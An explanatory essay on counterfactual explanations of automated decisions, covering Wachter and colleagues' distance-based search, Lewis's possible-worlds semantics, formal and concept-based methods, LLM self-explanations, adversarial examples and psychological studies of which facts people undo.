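Wachter and colleagues took the idea from theories of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to explanation, claiming that if someone would not believe p if q were false, then q explains why they believe p. Suppose a man trusts you because you are a Capricorn. "If you were not a Capricorn, he would not trust you" explains his trust, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual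 about a bank's program describes how the program would respond, and it can be true even if the program is bad at predicting who will repay.

An explanation of this kind states that the decision would have been different if some of the features the program uses, such as an applicant's income, had had specified new values and "all other variables had remained constant". According to Wachter and colleagues, the ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible and so describes a "closest possible world", an idea they trace to Lewis. But they say that several explanations describing different close worlds will often be more helpful, since the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter.

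### How the search works

Suppose that a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income minus half of their debt is at least 40, in thousands of pounds. An applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, which gives a score of 25, so the bank refuses. To find an explanation, Wachter and colleagues look for the imagined applicant x′ that solves this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

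- x is the actual applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10.
- f(x′) is the score that the program gives the imagined applicant, and y′ is the score we want, which is 40. The squared difference is zero if the imagined applicant scores exactly 40, and it grows the further the score is from 40.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applicants.
- λ sets how much it matters to reach the target score compared with staying close to the actual applicant.

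If λ is small, the best solution stays too close to the actual applicant. Suppose that raising income by 10 adds 1 to the distance and that debt stays the same. With λ at 0.01, the solution is an income of 40, which gives a score of only 35. With λ at 0.1 it is 44.5, and with λ at 1 it is 44.95. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. They also start the search from several random points, because it can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

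The distance has to put income, debt and other features on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest taking the change in each feature, dividing it by how much that feature typically varies, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90. The median is 30, and the incomes differ from it by 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60. The median of these differences is 10, so the MAD is 10. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, is about 25 here, mostly because of the applicant with an income of 90.

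Adding up plain differences tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. If debts also have a MAD of 10, the nearest successful applicant has an income of 45 and the same debt of 10, at a distance of 1.5. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest would have an income of 42 and a debt of 4, so the bank would have to mention both.

But the nearest case also depends on the other applicants. Suppose debts vary much more, with a MAD of 40. An applicant with an income of 40 and no debt also scores 40, and the distance to that case is 10/10 + 10/40 = 1.25, which is less than 1.5. The bank's rule and our applicant are the same, but the explanation has changed because other people's debts are different.

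Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with a program that predicts law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have to be different for the program to predict an average grade. For one student with an above-average prediction, three distances gave these answers:

| | College grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences, unweighted | −1.6 | 45.9 |
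| Squared differences, weighted by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Plain differences, weighted by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer includes a negative grade average, which no student can have. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so without weighting, a large change in someone's grades counts as a small one. The search also at first gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, when the data had only 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each value and keeping the nearer result.

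According to the corrected explanations, both black students in the example would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. So the program's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the outcome.

### Lewis's procedure in reverse

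Lewis starts with an antecedent, such as "If your income had been 45", and checks whether the bank grants the loan in the closest worlds where it is true. Wachter and colleagues start with the outcome, a granted loan, and look for the nearest input that produces it. They use that input as the antecedent of the explanation.

For our applicant, "If your income had been 45, the bank would have granted the loan" is true, since the score would be 45 minus half of 10, which is 40. "If your income had been 60, the bank would have granted the loan" is also true, with a score of 55. "If your income had been 44, the bank would have granted the loan" is false. The search selects 45 over 60 because it is nearer to the actual income. Lewis's account gives no reason to prefer the true counterfactual with the smaller change in income because, as with his kangaroos, the size of the change that the antecedent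 specifies does not matter.

The counterfactual "If the bank had granted the loan, your income would have been 45" has the outcome as its antecedent. It runs backwards from effect to cause, which Lewis's standard ordering usually rules out. The closest world where the bank grants the loan is probably one where the applicant still earns 30 and something different happens just before the decision, such as a fault in the program. So the search does not test this sentence by Lewis's standards either.

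Closeness does affect truth when the antecedent leaves something open. "If your income had been 45" does not mention debt. Suppose the applicant could only have earned 45 by taking a job far from home and borrowing 10 more to buy a car. With an income of 45 and a debt of 20, the score is 35, and the bank refuses. The counterfactual is then false if we let the debt change with the income, but true if we keep the debt at 10. The explanation that gives the smallest change is therefore the one most easily made false by other changes that come with it. "If your income had been 60" is true either way, because 60 minus half of 20 is 50.

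Wachter and colleagues keep the other features constant. They say that their method is more like Pearl's interventions than Lewis's miracles, but an intervention on income would still let its effects change, including the debt for the car. They admit that they naively treat the features as independent, but reply that building an accurate causal model is very hard and that people can use the explanations to check their records for mistakes. This is a good defense of using the explanations to check records. If a clerk typed 30 instead of 45, correcting the mistake would not have changed the debt on the form, so "If the form had said 45, the bank would have granted the loan" is true. But "If you had earned 45, the bank would have granted the loan" can still be false, and someone planning to apply again needs to know whether it is true.

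People may also read more into an explanation than it states. If told that 45 would have been enough, most applicants would assume that 60 would be too. That assumption holds for our bank's simple rule, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that it can fail for a random forest, a common type of program that combines many decision trees. In its example, changing the number of hours worked reverses the decision, but a larger change in the same direction restores the original decision.

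Lewis's account does not remove this problem. Suppose a program refuses a loan to an applicant whose income is 30, and would grant it at 45 but refuse it at 60. If worlds are closer when the applicant's income is nearer to 30, then in the closest world where it is at least 45, it is exactly 45. "If your income had been at least 45, the bank would have granted the loan" is therefore true, though it would badly mislead someone who earns 60 next year. Hájek's objection about heights applies here too, with practical consequences.

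### Treating inputs as possible worlds

*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) notes that it is not obvious how to apply Lewis's definition to programs that learn from data. Liu and Lorini (2021) give one precise way in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "grant" and "refuse". They consider classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no questions, and they treat each possible set of answers as a world. The fewer answers a world has that differ from those of the actual world, the closer it is. The number of differing answers is called the Hamming distance. They then apply Lewis's simpler definition, which is for orderings that always have closest worlds.

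In their example, Alice applies for a loan. The program accepts applicants only if they are employed and are either male or own property. Alice is employed, but she is a woman who rents, so the program rejects her. It would have accepted her if either her sex or her ownership of property had been different. "If Alice had been a man or an owner, the program would have accepted her" is true, because the program accepts her in both of the closest worlds.

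Liu and Lorini also distinguish true counterfactuals from a stricter kind of explanation. Suppose a bank refuses only applicants who have both missed a payment and gone bankrupt, and an applicant has done both. "If you had neither missed a payment nor gone bankrupt, the bank would have accepted you" is true, but avoiding either one would have been enough. Liu and Lorini call a set of features a contrastive explanation only if changing all of them can reverse the decision and changing just some of them cannot. They add this minimality requirement to the truth of the counterfactual, which does not depend on it.

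In *Counterfactual Reasoning via Grounded Distance*, Aguilera-Ventura, Herzig and colleagues prove that measuring closeness by counting changed facts is compatible with Lewis's logic if there is an unlimited supply of basic facts. Any formula that can be true under one of Lewis's orderings can also be true under an ordering that counts differences. Counting changed facts gave the wrong result for Boris and Olga, but we could add facts about what each of them wants until the count gives the right one. We cannot do this for a classifier, because its list of features is fixed. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues think that Hamming distance is right for yes-or-no classifiers because their inputs are independent of one another, but that assumption failed when a higher income brought a larger debt.

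Counting differences also guarantees a closest world, because the distance is always a whole number. Measuring the size of changes in features like income does not. If our bank required a score of more than 40, instead of at least 40, there would be no smallest sufficient change in income, just as there is no smallest height over seven feet.

### All the nearest cases, or only one

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, build on Liu and Lorini's work. They illustrate it with a classifier that has three yes-or-no features and gives the answer 1 if the first two are both 1 or the third is 1. We can imagine that the features are having a job, having savings and having a guarantor, and that 1 means the bank accepts. The applicant is at the point (1,0,0), with a job but no savings and no guarantor, and the bank refuses. Three cases differ from this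 one in a single feature:

| Case | Job | Savings | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| Without the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| With savings | 1 | 1 | 0 | accept |
| With a guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |

The last two cases are the nearest ones where the bank accepts. Ignatiev and colleagues combine them into a single antecedent: "If you had had savings or a guarantor, the bank would have accepted you." In general, their closest-world explanation lists all the nearest cases with a different decision and joins them with "or".

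As with Bizet and Verdi, all the nearest cases matter when we ask what would have been so had the bank accepted the applicant. It is arbitrary to answer that the applicant would have had savings, since a world in which they had a guarantor instead is equally close. Only "savings or a guarantor" holds in both. An explainer, meaning a program that produces explanations, usually makes the more modest claim that a certain change would have been enough. "If you had had savings, the bank would have accepted you" is true whether or not a guarantor would also have worked. One nearest case is therefore enough for a true explanation, though it can leave out something important. Alice might learn that owning property would have helped, but not that being a man would have helped too.

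Ties are common enough that people have looked for ways to break them. One example in Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, is based on data about criminal defendants. A white man under 25, charged with a minor offense and with no repeat offense, has a medium risk score. A black woman under 25 and a white woman over 45 both have low scores, and each differs from him in only two features. Hamming distance, which counts differing features, therefore cannot decide between "female and black" and "female and over 45" as the explanation. Lim and colleagues add a measure of how generally an explanation applies. In tests on 12 datasets, this left a single best explanation in over 80 percent of cases, and the top-ranked explanations covered more cases than randomly chosen minimal ones did. The added measure concerns how useful an explanation is, which Lewis's theory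 was not meant to measure.

### Saying what has to stay the same

"If you had had savings, the bank would have accepted you" does not specify whether the applicant would still have the job. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two standards for such explanations. An explanation is weakly valid if the decision changes when we put the new values into the actual case and keep everything else the same. It is strongly valid if every possible case with the new values gets a different decision from the actual one. An income of 45 is only weakly valid for our first applicant, because someone with that income and a debt of 20 would be refused. If no applicant owes more than 40, an income of 60 is strongly valid, since 60 minus half of 40 is still 40.

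According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing explainers use the weaker standard. They also prove that no explainer can always find a strongly valid explanation consisting only of new values. For example, new switch positions alone can't guarantee that the hallway light from the earlier experiment is off, because putting one switch down turns it off only if the other stays up. We must also say that one of the switches stays where it is.

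Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose conjunctive explanations, which have three parts. The first is the set of features to change, the second is an example of a case with these changes that gets a different decision, and the third is the set of features that must stay the same. Every case that has the new values and keeps the required old ones is certain to get the different decision. The applicant with a job would receive one of these explanations:

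- If you had savings and kept your job, the bank would accept you, whether or not you had a guarantor.
- If you had a guarantor, the bank would accept you, whatever happened to your job and savings.

The applicant can now see that the second option is more secure. From an explanation of this type, our first applicant would also learn that an income of 45 is enough only if the debt does not grow. The explanation cannot show whether the debt would grow, because that depends on the applicant's life and not on the classifier.

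Conjunctive explanations are also quicker to compute. Ignatiev and colleagues tested both types on 3,755 decisions by programs made of many decision trees, using 21 public datasets and a limit of five minutes per explanation. The search for all the nearest cases ran out of time on 428 decisions. Where it finished, it typically found 19 nearest cases, but in one instance it found 17,697, too many to give anyone as an explanation. The conjunctive method finished every time, usually in about half a second, and its explanations typically changed one feature and listed seven that had to stay the same.

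They also compared their method with an implementation of the search by Wachter and colleagues. On the same programs, that search found a case with a different decision 92 percent of the time and typically changed 16 features. That is surprisingly many, since Wachter and colleagues chose their distance because it tends to change few features. But the search minimizes the total weighted change, not the number of changed features, so the comparison somewhat favors the conjunctive method. The conjunctive method is faster, but it does not use any distance. It guarantees only that no feature on its list of changes is unnecessary, and a completely different list might be shorter.

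### Language models that explain their own decisions

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can make a decision and then write a counterfactual explanation of it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), including Russell, who had helped to propose counterfactual explanations in 2017, tested whether these explanations are true and minimal. They used three simple tasks, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask a model about all of them and work out the smallest change that would reverse each decision. Then they asked the model for a counterfactual and gave it the changed case in a new conversation to see whether its decision changed.

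When Mayne and colleagues simply asked seven models for a counterfactual, 97 percent of the changes the models gave on the income task reversed the decision. But across all three tasks, only 3 percent of the explanations gave the smallest change that would have worked. In 46 percent of its answers about house prices, for example, OpenAI's o3 described the largest possible house, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. o3 would have given such a house a high price, but this explains almost nothing about why it gave the actual house a low one.

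When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to reverse the decision. On the income task, the share of changes that reversed it fell from 97 to 36 percent. The share of explanations that gave exactly the smallest change rose, but only to 15 percent across the three tasks. The models therefore went from giving mostly true but unhelpful counterfactuals to giving mostly false ones.

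This result did not depend on how distance was measured. With the measure that Wachter and colleagues had suggested, the share of valid explanations by the model Llama 3.3 70B on the house price task fell from 100 to 13 percent when it was asked for minimal changes. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 always chose correctly when asked which of four houses was nearest to another. In 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own decision about the changed house. Telling it to make such predictions raised its share of valid explanations only from 21 to 23 percent.

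Mayne and colleagues write, citing Lewis's 1973 book, that philosophers have long thought counterfactual explanations should describe the closest possible world. But Lewis was explaining when a counterfactual is true, and a model's claim that a mansion would have received a high price is true on his account. The finding that these explanations are far from minimal is a criticism of their usefulness, and that criticism has to rest on what people want from an explanation.

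The models in the study are now old, and there is some evidence that the problem can be reduced. *Macro* (2026) describes a training method that rewards models for counterfactuals that reverse the decision with small changes. It raised validity, the rate at which the changes reverse the decision, by 12.55 percent without making the changes larger. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models of different sizes on two text classification tasks. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often a model's edits reversed its own decision. When asked to identify the reasons for a decision before editing the text, models made smaller edits that fell more often on words people had marked as important, but these edits reversed the decision less often. An explanation can therefore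 look more like one a person would give while becoming less accurate about the model.

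## Distance in raw measurements and distance in meaning

Wachter and colleagues' search for the nearest case with a different outcome works well on loan applications, where it produces a sentence about income that the applicant can understand. To a computer, a photograph is also a list of numbers, giving the brightness or color of each pixel. But when researchers run the same kind of search on a photograph, it tends to return an image that looks identical to the original but that the program labels as something else. Computer scientists call this an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a program gets it wrong.

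Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2014, mostly as a security problem. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask how finding the closest input that gets a different label can both explain a program's decisions to anyone and show how brittle those decisions are.

A simplified program shows how a change that nobody can see may reverse a decision. Suppose it classifies photographs of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is 0.01 for half of the pixels and −0.01 for the other half, and adds up the results. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by one level and darkening the others by one level raises the total by 100. Changing a single pixel by 100 levels is an equally large change in straight-line distance, but it moves the total by only 1. A search that minimises straight-line distance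 will therefore spread the change thinly over the whole picture. Our bank's rule used only income and debt, so reversing its decision requires changing at least one of those numbers.

### A better distance, or impossible images

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why the overlap need not worry them. They argued that researchers who produce adversarial examples use the wrong distances, which favor small changes to many variables. They also argued that the altered images do not come from the "space of real-images", and so do not describe possible worlds.

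Browne and Swift agree that an explanation should mention few features, but they deny that this is enough. Su and colleagues changed only one pixel in each image, and for most images they could still make a program give a wrong label. The altered pixel is visible, and a description of the change would mention only one feature. But nobody who wants to know why a program labeled a picture "building" would be satisfied to hear how red one pixel was.

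Browne and Swift also reject the claim that the images are impossible. People make and alter images all the time, and researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and found that programs still misclassified them. An attacker could plant such images where a program would encounter them. Lewis's theory does not help Wachter and colleagues here either, because it allows even worlds with wizards as possible, and so also allows a world where someone has edited an image file.

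Wachter and colleagues need a narrower requirement, that the new image be realistic. This requirement has proved useful in practice. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, report that standard methods are still prone to produce adversarial examples. Their method moves through a much smaller set of images that vary in relatively few ways, rather than changing pixels freely. They demonstrate it on handwritten digits and faces.

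### What the features mean to the listener

Browne and Swift argue that the features in an explanation must mean something to the person who receives it. Income, grade average and body-mass index do. Such features can explain a decision even when they reveal that it was unfair, as when a hiring program depends on an applicant's race. A single pixel's brightness means almost nothing to a person, and the things people would consider relevant in a photograph, such as a wheel or a window, are spread over many pixels. Mathematically, a list of pixel values and a list of meaningful features are the same kind of object, so a different calculation on the pixel values cannot supply the missing meaning.

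The method in *FIMAP*, by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, fits this answer. They present the smallest adversarial change as an explanation, because it points to the nearest place where the program's decision changes and so picks out the features that matter most to it. But they express changes in terms of the original features. If they had instead shifted the numbers that represent a categorical feature inside a program, they would have had to tell users what the shift meant.

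### Mistakes and nearness

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, offers a rival answer. An adversarial example has to be a case that the program gets wrong, while a counterfactual can be a case that it gets right. His argument uses an imaginary program that never makes mistakes:

1. The program gives the correct label to every image that has one.
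2. We show it a handwritten 3 and search for the nearest image with a different label. Suppose the search returns an image that the program labels "9".
3. Since the program is always right, the new image really is a 9, although it resembles the 3.
4. So this program has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, and the two cannot be the same thing under different names.

Freiesleben adds a lesser difference in how close the new case must be. He defines a counterfactual as an input at least as close to the original as any other input with a different label. An adversarial example only has to lie within whatever distance the attacker will accept. Attackers may even prefer a larger change, because it often works against other programs too. Extra distance does more harm in an explanation. Suppose a bank turns down a woman's application, and the nearest successful applicant is a woman who earns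 more. A man with that higher income would also succeed, but he is slightly further away. If the bank described his case to her, she would wrongly conclude that her sex had mattered.

Freiesleben argues against Browne and Swift that adversarial examples can have meaningful features. In one of his examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. Conversely, some methods seem to produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any high-level concepts from the program. So the meaning of the input features cannot define the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals.

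*Counterfactual Training* (2026) follows an older definition than Freiesleben's, on which an adversarial example is a change that people cannot perceive. Freiesleben's definition covers both faint noise and a sticker he mentions that makes image programs report a toaster. The older definition excludes the sticker because people can see it.

His account also explains why the search goes wrong on images in particular. An image of a digit with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades of gray can take about 10^1888 forms, and a program is trained on a tiny fraction of them. There are only a few labels, and the training images with different labels lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, so the program's label for it is unreliable. A program that uses a few well-understood features is usually more reliable on unfamiliar cases.

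Browne and Swift's answer better explains why a person learns nothing from faint noise, because a mistake can be very informative. Suppose an applicant should not get a loan. "If you had claimed two more pets, the bank would have granted the loan" then describes an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. Yet the statement is true, easy to understand, and useful to the bank's engineers.

Still, Browne and Swift ask for too much when they require an explanation to have meaningful features, either in the program's inputs or among the features it has learned to compute from them. The perfect program's inputs are pixels, but anyone can compare the original 3 with the nearby 9 and see which stroke has changed. The person has to understand the difference between the two cases, and they can do so even if the program's own features are meaningless to them.

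### Counting edits to concepts

One way to find differences that people understand is to measure distance between descriptions of images instead of between the images themselves. *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, by Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, starts from photographs in which people have already listed the objects, and links these objects to a hierarchy of concepts. A small hierarchy might place cats and dogs under "mammal", ants under "insect", and mammals and insects under "animal". Above "animal" is a top concept, which we can call "anything", that covers everything.

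The distance between two concepts is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. From "cat" to "dog" is two steps, by way of "mammal", and from "cat" to "ant" is four, by way of "mammal", "animal" and "insect". These distances set the costs of three kinds of edit:

- Replacing one concept with another costs the distance between them.
- Deleting a concept costs its distance from "anything", so deleting "cat" costs 3.
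- Adding a concept costs the same as deleting it, so adding "cat" costs 3 and adding "animal" costs only 1.

Each edit to a description has a weight, and the distance between two descriptions is the smallest total weight of edits that turn one into the other. Suppose one photograph's description is "cat, insect" and another's is "animal". We could generalize "cat" to "animal" (weight 2) and delete "insect" (weight 2), or delete "cat" (weight 3) and generalize "insect" to "animal" (weight 1). Both total 4, so the distance is 4.

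Filandrianos and colleagues explain a photograph's label by finding the shortest route from that photograph to another in the collection that has the desired label, possibly passing through other photographs. The length of each step is the concept distance between two photographs divided by the difference in the program's output, so a small edit with a large effect counts as a short step.

They applied this to a program that recognizes kinds of places. For one photograph that it labeled "bedroom", adding a child was enough to reach a photograph labeled "playhouse". For another, adding a cat was enough to reach "veterinarian's office". The program had mislabeled both of the photographs reached, which show bedrooms, and these explanations suggest what may have misled it. The researchers also combined many explanations and found that the edits that turned other places into a "computer room"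 often added people but never computers. They then checked the photographs that the program had labeled "computer room" and found that most contained no computers, only people at work in rooms that looked like laboratories.

A list of objects leaves out how the objects are related. *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) uses descriptions that can include relations, such as a person riding a motorbike. Relations help tell drivers from pedestrians, since both may appear next to a motorbike. The most important edits for turning pedestrians into drivers were adding that the person rides a wheeled vehicle, adding that they wear a helmet, and removing that they wear a hat.

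Dervakos and colleagues also asked 33 people to compare their method with a leading one that needs access to the inside of the program. The participants saw a photograph of a bird and the nearest counterfactual photograph that each method found, and chose the bird more similar to the original, ignoring posture and background. For one of the two programs tested, they chose the concept method's bird 35 percent of the time and the other method's 15 percent. For the other program, they chose them 24 and 14 percent of the time. In at least half of the comparisons for each program, they could not tell. The two methods often found very similar or identical photographs, so this is modest evidence for the concept method.

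### Two candidates in two orders

Pixel distance and concept distance can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose that a program labels a daytime photograph of a room "bedroom", and we want to know why it did not choose "veterinarian's office". The photograph has 10,000 pixels, and the hierarchy places "basket" directly under "anything". The program gives the label "veterinarian's office" to both of these candidates:

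| Candidate | Difference from the original | Pixel distance | Concept distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | a small cat in a basket in one corner | 400 pixels × 100 levels = 40,000 | 3 for the cat + 1 for the basket = 4 |
| Evening | a cat on the bed, and the whole room darker | 10,000 pixels × 50 levels = 500,000 | 3 for the cat |

Basket is more than twelve times closer in pixels, but Evening is closer in concepts, because the description lists only objects and so leaves out the light. The pixel ranking leads to the explanation "If there had been a cat in a basket in the corner, the program would have chosen 'veterinarian's office'." The concept ranking leads to the simpler explanation "If there had been a cat, the program would have chosen 'veterinarian's office'."

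*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) draws a corresponding distinction between sparse changes, which alter few features, and proximal changes, which keep the image similar overall. Evening is the sparser change and Basket the more proximal one. People who edit images do not automatically minimise pixel changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), participants made significantly smaller edits when told to edit minimally than when given no such instruction.

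A third candidate shows a weakness in both measures. Suppose we change every pixel by one level, as in an adversarial example, and the program again answers "veterinarian's office". The pixel distance is 10,000 and the concept distance is zero, because the description is the same, so this candidate is the closest on both measures. Freiesleben expected this, because an adversarial image looks almost identical to the original and any distance that matches human judgment should count it as close. He follows Ilyas and colleagues in thinking that the problem lies partly in the program, which has learned patterns that predict the right label in its training data but people do not use. Filandrianos and colleagues avoid the problem only because their candidates all come from a collection of ordinary photographs.

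However, explanations drawn from a fixed collection are harder to check. The pixel search runs the program on each altered image, which shows whether the label changes. The concept method compares two existing photographs, which may differ in ways that their descriptions omit. If the program was responding to the dim light in Evening, the sentence "If there had been a cat, the program would have chosen 'veterinarian's office'" may be false. Dervakos and colleagues admit that they cannot check such sentences, because they cannot edit the original photograph and run the program on the result. They suggest treating the explanation as a clue and testing the program on more photographs.

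Image generators can now make these edits. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into an image generator through a layer of concepts that people can interpret. Their method edits the image through these concepts, confines the changes to the most relevant regions and penalizes departures from the original. Practice is also moving away from invisible changes. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a good counterfactual image should contain a change that people can notice and understand, and ideally alter only one concept.

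Changing even a single concept leaves details open, as the antecedents of counterfactuals often do. There are many ways for a young person in a photograph not to be young. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) generates several images that fit the change and calculates the probability that the classifier would label the person as old. The explanation is therefore only that the change would probably have reversed the decision.

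### Whose concepts?

The Evening example depends on a list that contains cats and baskets but not light. Suppose we add "day" and "evening" to the hierarchy, both under "time of day", which is directly under "anything". Replacing "day" with "evening" then adds 2 to Evening's distance, making it 5. Basket is still at 4, so it is now closer, although the photographs and the program have not changed.

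Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make this kind of objection to every use of similarity between worlds. They argue that similarity is vague, that people always judge it from some standpoint, and that different ways of ordering worlds can give contradictory verdicts on the same counterfactual. They think causal models have the same problem, since somebody has to choose the variables and arrows. Pearl hoped that people share a mental model of how the world works, but Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people see the social world from very different positions. They also cite Nixon's button as a difficulty for similarity, but this is less convincing, because Lewis designed his 1979 ranking to deal with it.

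Kasirzadeh and Smart's best case concerns social categories. Nora, who is Latina, applies for a loan, and a program turns her down. Someone explains, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan." To make sense of this, we have to imagine a Nora who differs from the real one only in her race. In a concept hierarchy, that might be a single replacement with a distance of 2, the same as turning a cat into a dog. But many scholars think that race is partly made up of history, power and the way others treat people of a certain ancestry and appearance. If they are right, we cannot change Nora's race and leave the rest of her life as it was. Kasirzadeh and Smart think the explanation implicitly treats race as a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated.

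This objection is strong against a sentence about Nora herself but much weaker against one about her application form, because the program uses only the form. We can test "If the form had said 'white', the program would have granted the loan" by changing one word, without a theory of race. If the sentence is true, Nora has good evidence that the program discriminates. Even if it is false, the program might still discriminate through her address or her school, which would probably have been different if people had treated her family differently.

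The costs of edits also depend on what the explanation is for. Dervakos and colleagues let users set them by hand, and suggest an infinite cost for replacing "old" with "young", because nobody can become younger. That suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next. But if a program rejects people for being old, the infinite cost means no explanation will ever mention replacing "old" with "young". An applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs that edit to have a low cost.

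Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state what they take a social category to be, why they chose a particular meaning of "similar", and what they sacrificed by choosing it, but they do not conclude that designers should give up counterfactuals. Stating these things is easier with concepts than with pixels. Using pixel distance is also a choice, but people can read a list of concepts and complain that something is missing. Dervakos and colleagues partly checked for gaps by repeating their analysis of bedrooms and veterinarians' offices on a second collection of photographs, and got similar results. This guards against peculiarities of one collection, but cannot reveal concepts missing from both.

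### Looking for concepts inside the program

It would be better if the concepts came from the program itself. Browne and Swift imagined an explanation in terms of its neurons, the simple units that make up a neural network. In their made-up example, the program labeled an image "building" because neuron 41435, which responds to hubcaps, had a value of 0.32. With a value of 0.87, the program would have chosen "car". They doubted that anyone could produce a real explanation of this kind. Researchers had found a neuron that responded to many kinds of sports balls, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars, and some had no recognizable meaning. Combinations of neurons might be more meaningful, but there were endless ones to search.

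These doubts date from 2020, and researchers have since made progress with combinations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) studies networks that classify images. At each stage, such a network represents a patch of the image as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as "sky" corresponds to two directions in that space. One direction detects the concept by giving a weighted sum of the numbers that is high where sky is present. Moving the point along the other direction adds or removes the concept, so researchers can see how the network's answer changes. The method finds both directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand.

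Doumanoglou and colleagues also use the directions to intervene on a network's predictions and produce counterfactual explanations, which is close to what Browne and Swift imagined. Part of the problem of choosing concepts remains, because they name a direction by comparing the places where it detects something with images in which people have already marked objects. They can therefore only use names that those people used.

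Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a language model represents partway through its processing. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present the work as preliminary.

Researchers still can't list all of a network's concepts, and two leading teams have stopped making this their main goal. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, which had long aimed to break networks down completely into interpretable parts. Browne and Swift were too pessimistic about individual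 concepts, since researchers have found some of them. But without a full list, the smallest change among the concepts researchers have found may not be the smallest among those the network uses.

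## What people change when they construct counterfactual explanations

Concepts help an explanation only if people would use them themselves. We can find out which concepts people use by giving them a case and watching what they change. Psychologists were doing this long before banks automated loan decisions, mostly with stories in which something goes wrong.

### Which facts people undo

In one such story, a Mr. Jones dies on his way home from work when a truck runs a red light and hits his car. Some participants read that he left the office at his usual time but drove along the shore for the view instead of taking his regular route. Others read that he took his regular route but had left early to do some chores. All of them had to complete his family's recurring thought, "If only ...". Of the answers that mentioned the route or the time, over 80 percent changed the unusual one back to normal.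 Kahneman and Miller (1986) conclude in *Norm Theory* that people undo exceptions more readily than routines. The size of the change cannot be the reason, because swapping the shore road for the regular road is as big a change as the reverse.

People also expect more regret when a bad outcome follows unusual behaviour. Asked about two men who were each robbed by a hitchhiker they had picked up, 88 percent of people expected more regret from the man who almost never picks up hitchhikers than from the man who often does. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated three classic experiments of this type in two studies with 684 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction.

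Normality also guides which causes people pick out. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's theory that people prefer to imagine worlds where unlikely things have not happened. After a fire, they would imagine the arsonist not lighting the match rather than the air having no oxygen, although either would have prevented the fire.

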